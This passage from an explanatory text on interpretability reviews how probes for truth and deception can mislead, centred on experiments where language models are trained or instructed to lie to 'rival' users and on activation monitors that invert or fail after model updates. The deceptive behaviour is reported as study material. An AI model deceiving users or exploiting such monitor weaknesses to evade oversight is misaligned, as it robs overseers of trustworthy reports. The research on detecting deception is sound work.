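*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) recommends training probes on the most diverse data available, but warns that coverage is never guaranteed. It reports that some directions separate true from false statements across many domains. When the researchers intervened on the model, however, domain-specific directions worked better than these general ones. They suggest that a general direction may be a sum of several specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the probe that generalises best may not follow the direction the model uses.

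## When two labels coincide in the training data

In the kitchen-and-garage example, mixed training could remove the shortcut because setting and colour sometimes disagreed. If the key were in the red box in every kitchen story and in the blue box in every garage story, the labels "the key is in the red box" and "the story opens in a kitchen" would be identical. A probe trained on them might detect the colour, the setting or a mixture, and neither the training data nor new prompts of the same kind could show which. This problem is called aliasing, and it arises when two labels agree on every training example.

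Aliasing is a particular problem for lie detection. A developer who has only seen a model answer honestly has to train a truth probe on data where the truth and the model's answer always coincide. If the probe later scores below chance on a model that lies, that does not establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a probe scores below chance even though the truth remains easy to decode.

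### A game with an ally and a rival

In one trial of the game, the system prompt states that an access flag equals 1. The user claims to be an ally, asks for the flag's value, and gives a code for the reply in which L means 0 and K means 1. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite, so it should reply K. In the matching trial, only the user's claim changes, from ally to rival, and the model should reply L. Jayabahu recorded four labels for every trial.

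| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is the first (0) or second (1) of the pair in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit that the model's reply stands for | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial. If the model replied with the digit itself, the prescribed answer and the prescribed symbol would also coincide, and a probe might detect only which symbol the model was about to write.

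Jayabahu obtained deceptive models in two ways. Jayabahu trained some with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth, a reward of 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and penalties for the opposite choices. Others were ordinary chat models instructed to lie to rivals. For each layer, Jayabahu trained a logistic probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its reply.

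### One probe with two names

Let z_i be the secret bit in trial i and a_i the prescribed answer. Training on ally trials chooses w and b to minimise

Σ loss(z_i, w · h_i + b) + λ‖w‖²

where the second term discourages large weights. In every ally trial a_i = z_i, so replacing z_i with a_i leaves the whole expression unchanged. The "truth probe" and the "prescribed-answer probe" therefore have the same weights and give the same score to any activation.

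In rival trials a_i = 1 − z_i, so the two labels are opposites. Here are four rival trials with invented probe scores:

| Trial | Score | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

To score the probe as a truth detector, compare each trial whose bit is 1 (B and D) with each trial whose bit is 0 (A and C). Only B against C has the higher score on the correct side, so the AUROC is 1/4, or 0.25. To score it as a detector of the prescribed answer, compare the same four pairs with the sides exchanged. The three wrong pairs are now right and the right one is wrong, so the AUROC is 0.75. The same exchange happens in any set of rival trials, with ties counting half either way:

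AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

Jayabahu confirmed this at 751 combinations of model and layer, with no deviation beyond rounding error. The check only tests the code, since the equation follows from the labels. The equation doesn't determine which of the two AUROCs will be higher, because that depends on the activations.

### Results at the final layer

For the main comparison, Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials and another on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label for each. The table gives their AUROCs for the secret bit at the final layer, on rival trials that neither probe had seen.

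| Model | Rivals deceived | Allies told the truth | Ally-trained probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 99.8–100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, first recipe | 46.5% | 100% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, second recipe | 100% | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
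| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 100% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 100% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 99.6% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 means its output was reversed, as happened to the probe that read the setting when the colours were swapped. The ally-trained probe still had information about the bit, because reversing its output would give an AUROC of 0.994. The low score comes from the label used to train the probe and is not evidence that the model had erased the truth.

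The reversed score alone doesn't show that the model kept a record of the truth, though. If the final layer contained only the prescribed answer, a reversed probe would still rank rival trials by truth, because the prescribed answer and the truth determine each other in those trials. The mixed probe is better evidence. It had to fit the secret bit in both roles, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the role can do that, so it must have used something else. A positive weight on the prescribed answer helps with allies and hurts with rivals, while a weight on the role only shifts the scores of all trials in one role by the same amount.

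In four reward-trained models, the final-layer cosine between the weight vectors of the mixed probe and the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59. The mixed probe was therefore not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed, which would have given a cosine of −1. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on unseen ally trials, so the results don't confirm that it ranks truth correctly in both roles.

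In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly at middle layers, so it did not always follow the prescribed answer. In the first of the three runs, its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The labels were the same at every layer, so the change must come from the activations. Perhaps the model has determined its answer by the late layers and represents it more strongly than the original bit, but the experiment doesn't test this.

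### Models whose probes did not invert

The first Llama recipe produced a model that told every rival "1", and Mistral told every rival "0". Jayabahu found this by separating the rival trials by secret bit. The Llama model had told rivals the truth every time the bit was 1 and never when it was 0, and Mistral had done the reverse. Their deception rates were close to 50% only because each bit value came up about half the time. A check for a favourite letter missed the problem because the code changed from trial to trial, so both models used the two letters about equally.

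For these models, the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the actual answer was unrelated to either. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, so the probes mostly followed the truth. The two Llama models started from the same weights and trained on the same task, but with different step and batch sizes. Training data in which two labels coincide can therefore produce either kind of probe from the same starting model.

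The deception rate doesn't predict which kind will result. An instructed Mistral lied to every rival in a version of the game without the letter code, yet its probe scored 0.970. That model also told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it was hardly playing the game as intended. The final-layer AUROC was 0.056 or lower in every recorded configuration where a model was truthful to at least 98% of allies and deceived at least 99% of rivals. But the instructed Gemma's probe inverted just as strongly at a deception rate of 79.7%.

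An inverted probe might follow the answer the game prescribes or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same when a model lies to every rival, so results from the reward-trained Gemma can't distinguish them. Results from the instructed Gemma hint that the probe follows the prescribed answer. A yes-or-no readout that reproduced this model's answers would match the truth in about 20% of rival trials, giving an AUROC of about 0.20 on balanced data. The probe's AUROC was much lower, at 0.015, so it followed the prescribed answer more closely than the model's replies did. This isn't decisive, because the probe might have tracked how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. Jayabahu didn't compare the probe with the model's replies on trials where the model departed from the prescribed answer.

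### What mixed training added

The mixed probe had 700 training trials and the ally-trained probe about 350. Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal numbers of trials, so part of the gain could come from the extra data. More ally trials could not have resolved the ambiguity, since the labels would agree on those too, but training on them might have produced a different direction. The existing comparison shows that the bit was linearly decodable, but not how much of the difference between 0.006 and 1.000 came from separating the labels.

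Mixed training also needs rival trials with known answers. These are easy to produce in the game, but a developer monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have none. Like the mixed probes for writing style and prompt format, this one was tested on the same kind of task it was trained on. The random split could also have put the same prompt configuration in both the training and test sets.

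A larger doubt is that the mixed probe may have read only a copy of the word in the prompt, held in the activation at the last token. The system prompt states the secret bit, and the probe could decode the bit from layer 4 onwards. Finding a copy would still refute the claim that the information had gone, but it would be little evidence about whether the model keeps track of what is true.

### A bit that the model has to infer

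Jayabahu therefore wrote a version in which the prompt never states the bit. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and an overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q and 0 otherwise, so the bit is 0. Changing "fewer" to "more" would make it 1, and also swapping the two numbers would make it 0 again. Neither the numbers nor the rule alone is enough to predict the bit. A linear probe that could read only which queue was larger and which rule applied could not combine them correctly, for the same reason that it cannot combine the prescribed answer with the role.

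In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 at deeper layers. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes already read both ingredients of the comparison perfectly, while the probe for the bit scored 0.442 and 0.530. If the probe had been doing the comparison itself, it should have succeeded at those layers. The delay is good evidence that it was reading something the network had computed, although a linear probe might still use other features that appear only in the later layers.

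Jayabahu also trained a probe using only the "more" rule, which causes another form of aliasing because the bit is then the same as "the first quantity is larger". This probe scored 1.000 at layer 8, long before the inferred bit was decodable. When Jayabahu froze the probe and switched the rule to "fewer", it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, which shows that at those layers it had learned which number was larger.

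The probe trained with both rules also transferred to new wording. Jayabahu trained it on two of four prompt templates and applied it to the other two, where its AUROC was 0.984 at layer 28 and 0.931 at the last layer. The new templates had different subjects and phrasing but required the same comparison, so this isn't evidence that the probe transfers to other kinds of inference.

These experiments did not reproduce the main result with an inferred bit. In a repeat with 1,000 trials, the instructed Gemma told allies the truth 73.3% of the time and deceived rivals 54.5% of the time, and its ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374. Three attempts to reward-train a model on this version produced none that distinguished allies from rivals. The instructed Llama-3.1-8B answered allies correctly about half the time, no better than guessing, and its mixed probes reached 0.872 and 0.958.

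It is still unclear whether a model uses the information that the mixed probe reads. A model that reliably tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite must use the secret bit somewhere, but it could do so before the layer that the probe reads. Jayabahu added the probes' directions to the activations in the original game to see whether the answers changed. In the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was larger than a typical activation. In the instructed Gemma, the ally-trained direction changed answers much more than the mixed one did, although the mixed probe was better at reading the truth. Each experiment pushed the activations the same way on every trial, so a change in answers might only reflect a general bias towards answering "1".

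### Refitting the probe for each condition

Aliasing also affects comparisons between prompts, checkpoints or models. An experimenter can apply one frozen probe to every condition or refit a probe in each. If the refitted scores differ, the model's activations may have changed, or probe training may have selected a different direction.

Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B by varying its instructions while keeping its weights fixed. The 15 instructions to deceive rivals ranged from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie without exception. In this version of the game, the model answered with the digit itself. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and used its frozen direction for the other 14 instructions. Jayabahu also trained a new probe for each of those 14 on its own ally trials.

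The frozen probe's AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' scores alone would suggest that some wordings invert the model's representation of truth. Under the strictest instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were 100% accurate on unseen ally trials, so testing them only on honest answers would not have revealed this difference.

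Such different probes can pass the same check because each has several thousand weights and only about 350 ally trials to fit. Many directions separate those trials perfectly, but in rival trials some of them correlate positively with the truth and others negatively. A modest change in the activations can alter which of these directions training finds.

Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread. Jayabahu found 12 pairs of instructions under which the model deceived rivals at nearly the same rate, within five percentage points. The refitted AUROCs within a pair differed by a median of 0.335, compared with 0.025 for the frozen scores in the 10 pairs that had two. The activations also changed with the wording, and from layer 16 onwards they changed more in rival trials than in ally trials for all 14 versions. The refitted scores reflect both this change and the change of probe. Jayabahu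 tried only one reference instruction, so another frozen probe might have been less stable.

As with altered inputs, a frozen probe tests whether one fixed direction still works, and a refitted probe tests whether the label is still decodable. But a refitted probe needs new training data that separate the label from its alternatives, and Jayabahu's were trained only on ally trials, which don't. Their low scores therefore don't show that the truth was harder to decode. The frozen probe's score of 0.986 shows that the truth was still just as decodable.

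In other cases the refitted probe is more informative. Jayabahu froze a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit and applied it to the task with an inferred bit. For the reward-trained Gemma, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a mixed probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The truth was decodable in both tasks, but along different directions.

The choice matters for monitors because developers keep updating their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that frozen probes kept working largely as before when the model's weights were stored at lower precision, but often became unreliable after light fine-tuning. The signal was usually still present, but the probe's old direction no longer lined up with it. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired a probe without new labels.

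Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed probes through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probes read which item a prompt had paired with a given name. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. Because a refitted probe's loss of accuracy doesn't measure how much information has disappeared, Ravulapalli and Chadha reject attributing 7.2 points of the frozen probe's loss to vanished information and the other 7.8 to a rotated representation.

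The prompts used to train a probe can affect its performance more than anything else about it, even when the evaluation data are fixed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared about 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompts used to train them accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. Refitting a probe under a new prompt can therefore produce a very different probe.

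### Other labels that coincide

Negation gives a simple example of aliasing. If every training statement is affirmative, the label "this statement is true" always matches the label "this statement would be true without the word 'not'". On negated statements, the two labels are opposites. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements combines one direction that points from false to true for all statements with another that reverses when a statement is negated. They separated the two by adding negated statements to the training data.

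Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already described the ambiguity between truth and output. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In addition problems, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the model's answer, since the two match on those prompts. On Bob's prompts, probes at middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Probes at later layers were less predictable. These results fit Jayabahu's, where the ally-trained probes also tracked the truth at middle layers. They suggest trying earlier layers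 when no labelled lies are available.

Labels can also agree on most examples without agreeing on all of them. Many deception datasets, like Kumar's, use the instruction to be honest or to lie as the label. If a dataset contains equal numbers of each, the share of examples on which this label agrees with actual lying is

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. In Jayabahu's game, one Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of rival trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. A Gemma-2-9B that obeyed both instructions perfectly had a γ of 1, and no test on those examples could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. The formula needs no activations, so an experimenter can apply it before training anything. It also helps to plan the size of a test set. With γ at 0.95, collecting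 25 examples on which the labels disagree takes about 500 trials.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied two labels that usually agree naturally: whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu recorded the activation at the end of each answer, then asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer. The informative cases were correct answers the model confidently rejected and wrong answers it confidently endorsed.

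Lu derived a direction from the difference between average activations for correct and incorrect answers, without using the model's judgements. When Lu applied it to the other subject, it ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in all eight combinations of model and subject. The direction labelled "correctness" therefore tracked the model's opinion of its answer, even though the training data included some conflicts between the two. This may be partly because a difference of averages includes every feature that is more common among correct answers, without discounting those that merely accompany correctness. Lu kept only confident judgements, and only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

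## Comparing the readout with the model's behaviour

A readout may respond correctly to every edit and still be unrelated to the model's answer. To look for a connection, an experimenter can edit the inputs and check, item by item, whether the readout changes when the answer does. This is a simple first test of whether the model uses the information, because it needs no intervention inside the network.

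Overall rates of change don't show whether the model's answer and the probe's readout change on the same prompts. Suppose an edit changes the answer on 60 of 100 box prompts and the readout on 60 of them. The two sets could be identical or share as few as 20 prompts. If the changes were unrelated, the sets would share about 36.

### Four possible results

| Readout | Answer | Simplest explanation | Other explanations |
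|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model uses what the readout detects | The edit reaches each by a separate route, or the readout detects the coming answer |
| Changes | Stays the same | The information is decodable but unused | Another source supports the same answer, or the effect is too small to change it |
| Stays the same | Changes | The readout relies on something else | The readout has a second source, or the edit changed the answer by making the input strange |
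| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither depends on the edited content | Both have another source, or the edit left the fact in the input |

Even perfect agreement in the first row doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. The network could store two copies of the key's colour, with later layers reading one and the probe reading the other. Every edit to the key sentence would then change both the model's answer and the probe's output, even though the model never uses the copy the probe reads. Only an intervention on the activations, such as erasure, can detect this.

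In the second row, an experimenter who records only the final answer can easily miss a small effect. After an edit, the model might still answer "red" even though its probability for "red" has fallen from 95% to 60%. Comparing the probabilities, or the scores behind them, would show the change.

Redundant sources need a separate control. Suppose the prompt gives the key's location in two sentences, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only single deletions would conclude that the model used neither. Deleting both changes the answer. This shows that the model can use at least one of the sentences, but not which one it relied on when it had both.

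### Changing or removing a whole image

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text of a question. These models suit this kind of test because an experimenter can remove or replace the image without changing the question.

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) show in *From Perception to Integration* why the comparison has to be made item by item. They gave four models 100 pairs of images and asked which side of each image contained more red circles. The correct side always differed between the two images in a pair. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B was right on 52.0% of the images but got both images right in only 7.0% of the pairs. If every reply named a side, these figures imply that it gave the same answer to both images in 90% of the pairs. Its answers hardly depended on what differed between the images, which we could not tell from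 the 52.0% alone.

Models also answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) called this a mirage and tested whether activations recorded with the image present reveal that the model would have answered the same way without it. They ran Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL on two medical benchmarks and one covering college subjects, with and without the images. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. They left out cases where the model answered both times but the answers or their wording differed too much.

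The topic of a question could predict these labels, so Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes rewording a question made the model decline instead of answering. When the five versions of a question produced both labels, the researchers matched one response of each kind, so each pair had the same image and nearly the same question. This gave 164 training and validation examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen. A larger dataset included labelled responses whether or not they had a match.

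They trained four types of probe on the residual stream: a linear probe on one layer, a small neural network on one layer, a linear probe on all layers together, and a linear probe on the difference between activations with and without the image. Their text baseline was a Naive Bayes classifier on the words of the response. The table gives accuracy for the three benchmarks combined.

| Model and training data | Linear | Small network | All layers | Difference | Text baseline |
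|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, matched pairs | 72.2% | 72.8% | 64.0% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| Ovis, larger dataset | 71.4% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 92.1% | 75.7% |
| Qwen, matched pairs | 61.2% | 60.4% | 57.0% | 77.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen, larger dataset | 59.0% | 72.7% | 70.4% | 84.4% | 72.8% |

On the larger dataset, the text baseline beat the linear probe for both models, on each benchmark and on all three combined. When the questions were matched, the linear probes led by 7 to 9 points instead. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect something deeper than wording. But the lead is modest, and a fine-tuned language model might close it, as DeBERTa did in Kirin's experiment.

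### Why difference probes have an easier task

The difference probe is by far the most accurate in the table, but it gets more information than the others. Its input is

Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

so it needs a second run of the model for every example. Subtraction helps in two ways. First, it cancels features that depend on the question and are the same in both runs. Suppose a direction in the activations varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3, and the image adds 2 to it in non-mirage cases and nothing in mirage cases. If each run also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe on the first run alone can reach about 63% accuracy. A probe on the difference can reach 92%, although the image has the same effect in both cases.

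The second advantage is that the difference probe compares activations from the same two conditions, with and without the image, whose responses Ben-Levi and colleagues compared to make the labels. A single-example probe has to predict from one run what the model would do in the other. The paper also doesn't specify whether the activations without the image came from the original response or from the one the model wrote without the image. If they came from the latter, every non-mirage example would include the model's own statement that it couldn't answer, which would reveal the label.

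The 91.8% is therefore not a fair measure of how well the activations from an ordinary response reveal a mirage. The difference probe also doesn't seem very useful for detecting mirages by this definition, because anyone who can run the model without the image can compare the two answers. A probe on the activations from the run without the image would have been a good control, since it would show how much of the score comes from that run alone.

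*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) included this control in an experiment on image captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a caption for each image, and the researchers then ran the same caption through the model with and without the image. They trained small neural networks to predict which tokens belonged to hallucinated passages, using labels from object-detection programs rather than from a comparison of the two runs.

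For hallucinated tokens, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.661 with the image, 0.638 without it, and 0.717 for the difference. Subtraction therefore helped even when the labels came from elsewhere, but it raised F1 by only 0.056. More surprisingly, the classifier did almost as well without the image as with it. It could not have compared the caption with the picture, so it must have used cues in the text. Sun and colleagues suggest it learned that hallucinations are more common towards the end of a caption.

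### Does an unchanged answer mean that the image went unused?

Ben-Levi and colleagues label responses according to how the model behaves when the image is removed. A model might read the answer from an X-ray but guess the same answer without it. Its response with the X-ray would then be labelled mirage-like, even though the model had used the image. They acknowledge that the labels are a heuristic, because nobody can tell from a response alone whether the image influenced it.

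Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question alone helps, by comparing the log-probability of the correct answer after the real question and after the empty prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the question raised the log-probability by an average of 1.20 on the college benchmark and 0.30 on one medical benchmark, but lowered it by 0.41 on the radiology benchmark. Redundancy between question and image is therefore a more likely explanation for unchanged answers on the first two benchmarks than on the radiology benchmark. They hypothesise that in radiology the model instead behaves as if an image were present, but their evidence is correlational.

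Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images gradually instead of removing them. They gave three models questions from twelve benchmarks and repeated each question at seven levels of blur, the strongest of which made outlines unrecognisable. The share of answers that stayed the same at every level, averaged across the benchmarks, was 32.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. This measure excludes answers that changed and later returned by chance.

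The unchanged answers were often correct. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% on clear images to 56.8% at the strongest blur. Among the answers that never changed, accuracy was 93.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks give credit to predictions that do not change when detail is removed.

A model may answer without using the image when it is blurred, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the clear image. For example, a model could read every clear image perfectly and answer "no" to every blurred one. On 100 questions, half with the correct answer "yes", blurring would cut its accuracy from 100% to 50%. The 50 correct "no" answers would stay the same, even though the model used every clear image. Unchanged answers are the same as the answers to the clear images, so their high accuracy measures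 performance on clear images. A better test would be to replace a picture of an empty table with one that shows the object in question, because a model that uses the image should then switch from "no" to "yes".

Zhou and colleagues note that an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored all visual evidence. When they also tried removing the images completely, the models gave the same answer as before to 43.8–46.9% of the questions, but their accuracy fell from 54.7–68.1% to 34.2–37.8%. This drop shows that the images mattered for many questions.

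### When another source supplies the same facts

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested redundancy directly. They let Qwen2.5-VL-32B process an image and a question, then stopped the tokens of its answer from attending to the image tokens. Everything the model had already computed stayed in place. The measure was

knockout loss = accuracy with image access − accuracy without it

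In one task, the model had to count the objects of a given colour in a synthetic scene. When it reasoned step by step, cutting off access to the image made it less accurate, unless the prompt also listed the colour, shape and location of every object. Accuracy still fell when the list left out the colours or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length. The image was the same in all these conditions, so the loss depended on whether the text supplied the colours. The unchanged accuracy with the full list doesn't show whether the model relied on the image or the list when it had both.

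The model's own activations can also be a second source of the information. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, cutting off the answer tokens from the image caused no loss, but cutting off the question tokens in the earlier layers did. This suggests that the question tokens already contained the image information required for the answer. An experimenter who blocked only the answer tokens could wrongly conclude that the model had not used the image.

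Osaka and colleagues then held the visible text constant. They replayed the first 64 tokens of a response with or without image access for the question tokens, and cut off the answer's access to the image from token 65 onwards. The table gives accuracy on 100 synthetic scenes. The first two rows use responses the model originally wrote with image access for the question, and the last two use responses written without it.

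| Original response | Question's access during replay | Accuracy before cut-off | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access | Allowed | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| With access | Blocked | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Without access | Allowed | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| Without access | Blocked | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

Within each pair of rows, the first 64 tokens are identical, but the loss is larger when the question tokens had no access to the image. So the text alone cannot explain how much the model still depends on the image. Osaka and colleagues found this in Qwen but did not establish it for InternVL3-14B, the second model they studied.

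A model can also use its own response as a source of information. Blocking Qwen's access to the image before it had written any of the colours it needed lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it after Qwen had written enough of them made no difference. Replacing the stored image information with that of a recoloured scene also shifted answers towards the new count only before that point. This doesn't prove that writing the colours down caused the change, because the model may have settled on its answer by then.

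Osaka and colleagues point out that zero loss in accuracy means only that the average stayed the same. Some answers may have become right while others became wrong, and other routes through the network may have compensated.

### Correct counts that don't reach the answer

Zhou and colleagues also studied cases where the model's answer should change but doesn't. They used pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar number, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. A model often answers "two" for both when asked how many legs the animal has. They wanted to know whether the model's activations contained the correct count anyway.

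At every layer, Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict a count from 1 to 9 using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They looked at edited images for which the model had given the familiar count. In 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%. They considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on unseen ordinary images and that came before the familiar count became dominant and stayed so.

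These figures suggest that the models often encoded the correct count but still answered with the familiar one. However, a probe at any one of several layers could meet the criterion, so some cases may be due to chance. It would help to know how often a third count, neither correct nor familiar, met the same criterion.

The training data also raise the aliasing problem, because Zhou and colleagues trained the probes only on images that the model had counted correctly, so the true count always matched the model's answer. At later layers, the probes increasingly predicted the familiar count. This could mean that the correct count had become harder to decode, or just that the probes tracked the model's answer, as Jayabahu's ally-trained probes did at late layers. Training probes on both correct and incorrect answers could distinguish these explanations.

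The next test compared changes within 197 pairs. The 3B model gave the right answer for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it kept its original answer after the edit. For each pair, Zhou and colleagues computed two changes:

u = s(edited) − s(original)

M = t(edited) − t(original)

For each pair, the probe's score for the familiar count is subtracted from its score for the edited one, and the same difference is calculated from the model's output scores. If the model uses what the probe detects, pairs with a large difference in probe scores should also have a large difference in output scores. This comparison can find a shift towards "three" even when the model still answers "two".

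For layers 12 to 23, M rose by only 0.123 for each standard deviation of u, so the middle-layer readout could change without a matching change in the output. For layers 24 to 35, M rose by 0.876, or by 0.909 when the researchers worded the question differently. The two other models also showed a consistent positive relationship in their later layers.

The strong relationship in the last layers is expected, because the model computes its output from the final layer's activation at the same token that the probe reads. The weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative, but it may be partly due to poor probes. Their accuracy on ordinary images rose sharply only after layer 16, and noise in a readout weakens its correlation with any other measure.

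### Swapping activations between images

To test whether these activations affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the 3B model on the original image and replaced the last prompt token's activation, one layer at a time, with the one from the edited image. They then measured how far the output scores moved towards the edited count. The average shift was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the last layer. Most of the increase came from the attention step in layer 27.

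The 0.301 is the entire difference between the two runs, since replacing the final activation at that token exactly reproduces the model's output for the edited image. A swap at layer 27 therefore transferred about three quarters of the difference. The difference was small, which fits the model's tendency to keep its answer.

Swaps at early layers had almost no effect, but this doesn't mean the model ignored the image at those layers. The image tokens still held the original image, and later layers could read it from them. The experiment shows at which layer the last token begins to carry information that matters for the answer.

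Xu and colleagues swapped the activations of the image tokens instead. In their four tasks, the model had to identify the colour of a marked object, the side with more dots, the position of one object relative to another, or the full shape of a partly hidden object. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the image tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer. As a control, they trained another probe on the question tokens from a run without the image.

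The question-only probes stayed near chance on the first three tasks, so the questions alone did not reveal the answers. They did better on hidden shapes because each question listed four of the six possible shapes. A random guess from those four is correct 25% of the time, compared with 17% for a guess from all six. The probes on image tokens outperformed the question-only probes at most layers.

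For the swaps, Xu and colleagues used pairs of images that differed in the feature that determined the answer. They replaced one image's activations with the other's and checked whether the output scores moved towards the other image's answer. Any replacement might disturb the scores, so they also swapped in activations from an unrelated image with the same answer as the first. Their measure was

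effect = 100 × [P(shift after matched swap) − P(shift after control swap)]

where a shift is any movement towards the answer of the matched image. In early and middle layers, matched swaps produced such shifts more often than control swaps. At the last layer they tested, the advantage was no longer consistent, even though some of the answers were still decodable from late layers.

This is a clear case of information that remains readable after it has stopped having a measurable effect from that location. Together with Zhou and colleagues' results, it fits the explanation that the model copies what it needs from the image tokens to later tokens, while the original information remains in the image tokens. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither tests this explanation directly.

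Xu and colleagues had only 18 to 75 usable pairs for each model and task, because they kept only pairs the model answered correctly. Their measure counts how often the scores moved at all, not how often the answer changed. A swap also replaces all the activations at the image tokens, so it carries over any differences between the images that the probe doesn't detect. A positive effect therefore shows that those activations matter to the answer, but not that the model uses the direction the probe found.

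## Testing decoders that answer in words

A verbalizer can draw on its own knowledge as well as on the activations it reads from the target model. If it can infer from an activation that the prompt mentioned the United States, it can name the dollar as the currency even when the activation contains nothing about money. The answer would be correct but would reveal nothing about the target model beyond the text of the prompt.

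### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The experimenter runs the target on an input, saves the activation at one token, and runs the verbalizer on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". During this run, the experimenter replaces one of the verbalizer's activations with the saved one, and the verbalizer completes the sentence. If the two are different models, the experimenter first fits a linear map with an offset from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

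Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a dataset of questions and answers about activations. The verbalizer receives the activations of every input token at one layer. This gives it more information than the single activation in Patchscopes, but also makes the original text easier to recover.

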